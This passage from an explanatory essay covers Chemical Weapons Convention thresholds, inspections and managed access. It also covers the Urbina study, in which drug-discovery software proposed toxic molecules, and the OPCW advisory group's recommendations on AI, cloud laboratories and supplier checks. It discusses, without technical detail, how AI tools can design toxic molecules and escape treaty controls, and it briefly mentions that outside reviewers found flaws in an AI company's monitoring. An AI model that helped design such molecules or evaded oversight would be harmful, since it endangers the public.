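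Whether a site meets the thresholds also depends on how the company divides production among its plants. The American regulations, published in the eCFR, count a plant's output of a Schedule 3 chemical towards the site's total only if that plant made more than 30 tonnes. An output of 50 tonnes would therefore count if one plant made all of it, but not if two plants made 25 tonnes each.

### Private companies and their secrets

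The treaty binds governments, so each government has to pass laws that bind companies and individuals. Britain did this with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects declarations from British companies, sends them to the OPCW and arranges the inspections, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. The department also licenses work with Schedule 1 chemicals, so a laboratory below the treaty's 100-gram limit may still need the government's permission.

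The *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (Federal Register, 2006) require American companies to file reports and admit international inspectors. India copied the treaty's purpose test into its own Act (Indian Kanoon). Countries can also go further than the treaty. Canadian government rules apply to sites that make more than three tonnes of most Schedule 3 chemicals, a tenth of the treaty's threshold.

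These laws apply regardless of a company's size. A firm with five employees that makes 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical has to declare it, while a multinational that makes 20 tonnes does not. This works well for bulk chemicals because the danger depends on the quantity, which an inspector can check against deliveries, storage tanks and sales records.

Companies let foreign inspectors in partly because the treaty limits what the inspectors can learn. Declarations of Schedule 3 production give only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Other governments can ask for the name of the chemical and the site, but they don't receive the range under this rule. The treaty also has an annex on confidential information, which is as binding as the rest of the treaty.

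During an inspection, officials from the host country accompany the inspectors. Under guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, these escorts' duties include protecting the company's confidential information. Inspectors can spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and must give at least 48 hours' notice. At sites with Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, they get 24 hours and must give 120 hours' notice. They can see company records at these sites only if they and the government agree that it would help, and they need the government's consent to send samples to an outside laboratory.

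Under the treaty's method for protecting secrets, called "managed access", staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. This is a sensible compromise at a chemical plant, where inspectors can learn most of what they need from pipes, tanks and samples, but it would be a poor one at an AI company, where the computers hold nearly all the evidence. The outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 found its flaws because they could read internal code.

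### A toxic molecule on a computer

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* as a warning. They reported that software for finding medicines could also propose large numbers of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina.

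This was weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. The researchers didn't make any of the new molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as the software predicted, or how many a chemist could make. An attacker would still need ingredients, equipment and skill. But the episode showed that a small team could do the first part of the work, the search for candidate molecules, without handling any chemicals.

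The treaty's verification system cannot count a molecule that exists only as a design, because its thresholds are set in grams, kilograms and tonnes, and the treaty defines "production" as the formation of a chemical through a reaction. A new molecule is also probably not on any of the treaty's schedules, so even a laboratory that went on to make a small amount might have nothing to declare.

A lower threshold wouldn't help. The quantity of a physical chemical gives some indication of its purpose, because a researcher needs a few grams and an army needs tonnes. But a researcher who wants to warn the public and an attacker who wants to poison people would each need only one copy of the same design file.

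The purpose test works better, because the treaty forbids its members to "develop" chemical weapons as well as to make them, and designing a molecule for use in an attack could reasonably count as development. Urbina and his colleagues had a permitted purpose, so on that reading the ban would distinguish their work from an attacker's even if both used the same software. But nobody would find out about the attacker. The treaty gives inspectors no routine reason to visit a company that only designs molecules, and if they did visit, staff could hide the work by logging off the computers.

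A rule triggered by company size would not have covered the work, because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was far below both Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold and California's revenue threshold. A threshold for training compute would very probably have missed it too, because specialised chemistry models can be tiny compared with the models behind chatbots. Lowering these thresholds far enough to include the company would also bring in many ordinary drug and software firms.

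An activity-based rule could cover the work by restricting software that proposes toxic molecules. But drug companies and regulators have to predict toxicity to avoid it, so the rule would need an exception for legitimate work. Officials would then have to judge purpose again.

### What the treaty's scientific advisers recommend

At its 2024 session, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, heard briefings on machine learning and laboratory automation (OPCW 2024) and recommended setting up a temporary working group on AI. The group began work on 1 January 2025 (OPCW 2025) and published its findings in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW 2026).

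The group cites the Urbina study as a sign that AI can reduce the expertise people need to explore dangerous chemicals. It is also concerned about AI tools that plan how to make a molecule, and about "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, identified 15 operators of such laboratories. Somebody could in principle design a molecule and have it made without buying ingredients or touching equipment, so monitoring purchases would not detect every case.

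A cloud laboratory at least has a physical site, and the treaty's rules apply to what it makes there. But a small research order for a Schedule 1 chemical could fall under the 100-gram exemption, and an order for a new, unscheduled molecule would normally be far too small to declare. The operator might be the only person able to notice that something was wrong. The group therefore discusses checks that providers could run themselves, such as verifying customers' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

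These checks would move part of the decision about what is dangerous from governments to software companies. They would also do little about open-source tools that people run on their own computers, and the group lists such tools among the products already available. It recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of suppliers, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and talk to those suppliers about the risks. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the OPCW can do little more than talk to suppliers.

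The group also wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. Its suggestions include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". A supplier could look for the first two in its records. Because a student, a toxicologist and a poisoner might all ask similar questions, the third requires somebody to judge the purpose of the work, which is what the warning signs were supposed to help with.

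The group also recommends that the OPCW itself use AI to identify dangerous relatives of known chemical weapons, predict their properties and find ways of making weapons from ingredients that aren't on the schedules. It says that thousands of these possible relatives may be about as lethal as the known weapons but fall outside current controls. These searches could help the OPCW detect new threats and improve its lists before an attack, rather than after one, as it did with the Novichok agents.

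The project would be lawful because its purpose is protective, but an attacker might run much the same search. The project's results would also be dangerous if they leaked. The OPCW would have to decide which of its 193 member governments could see the results, and members can't add a chemical to the schedules without telling one another what it is.
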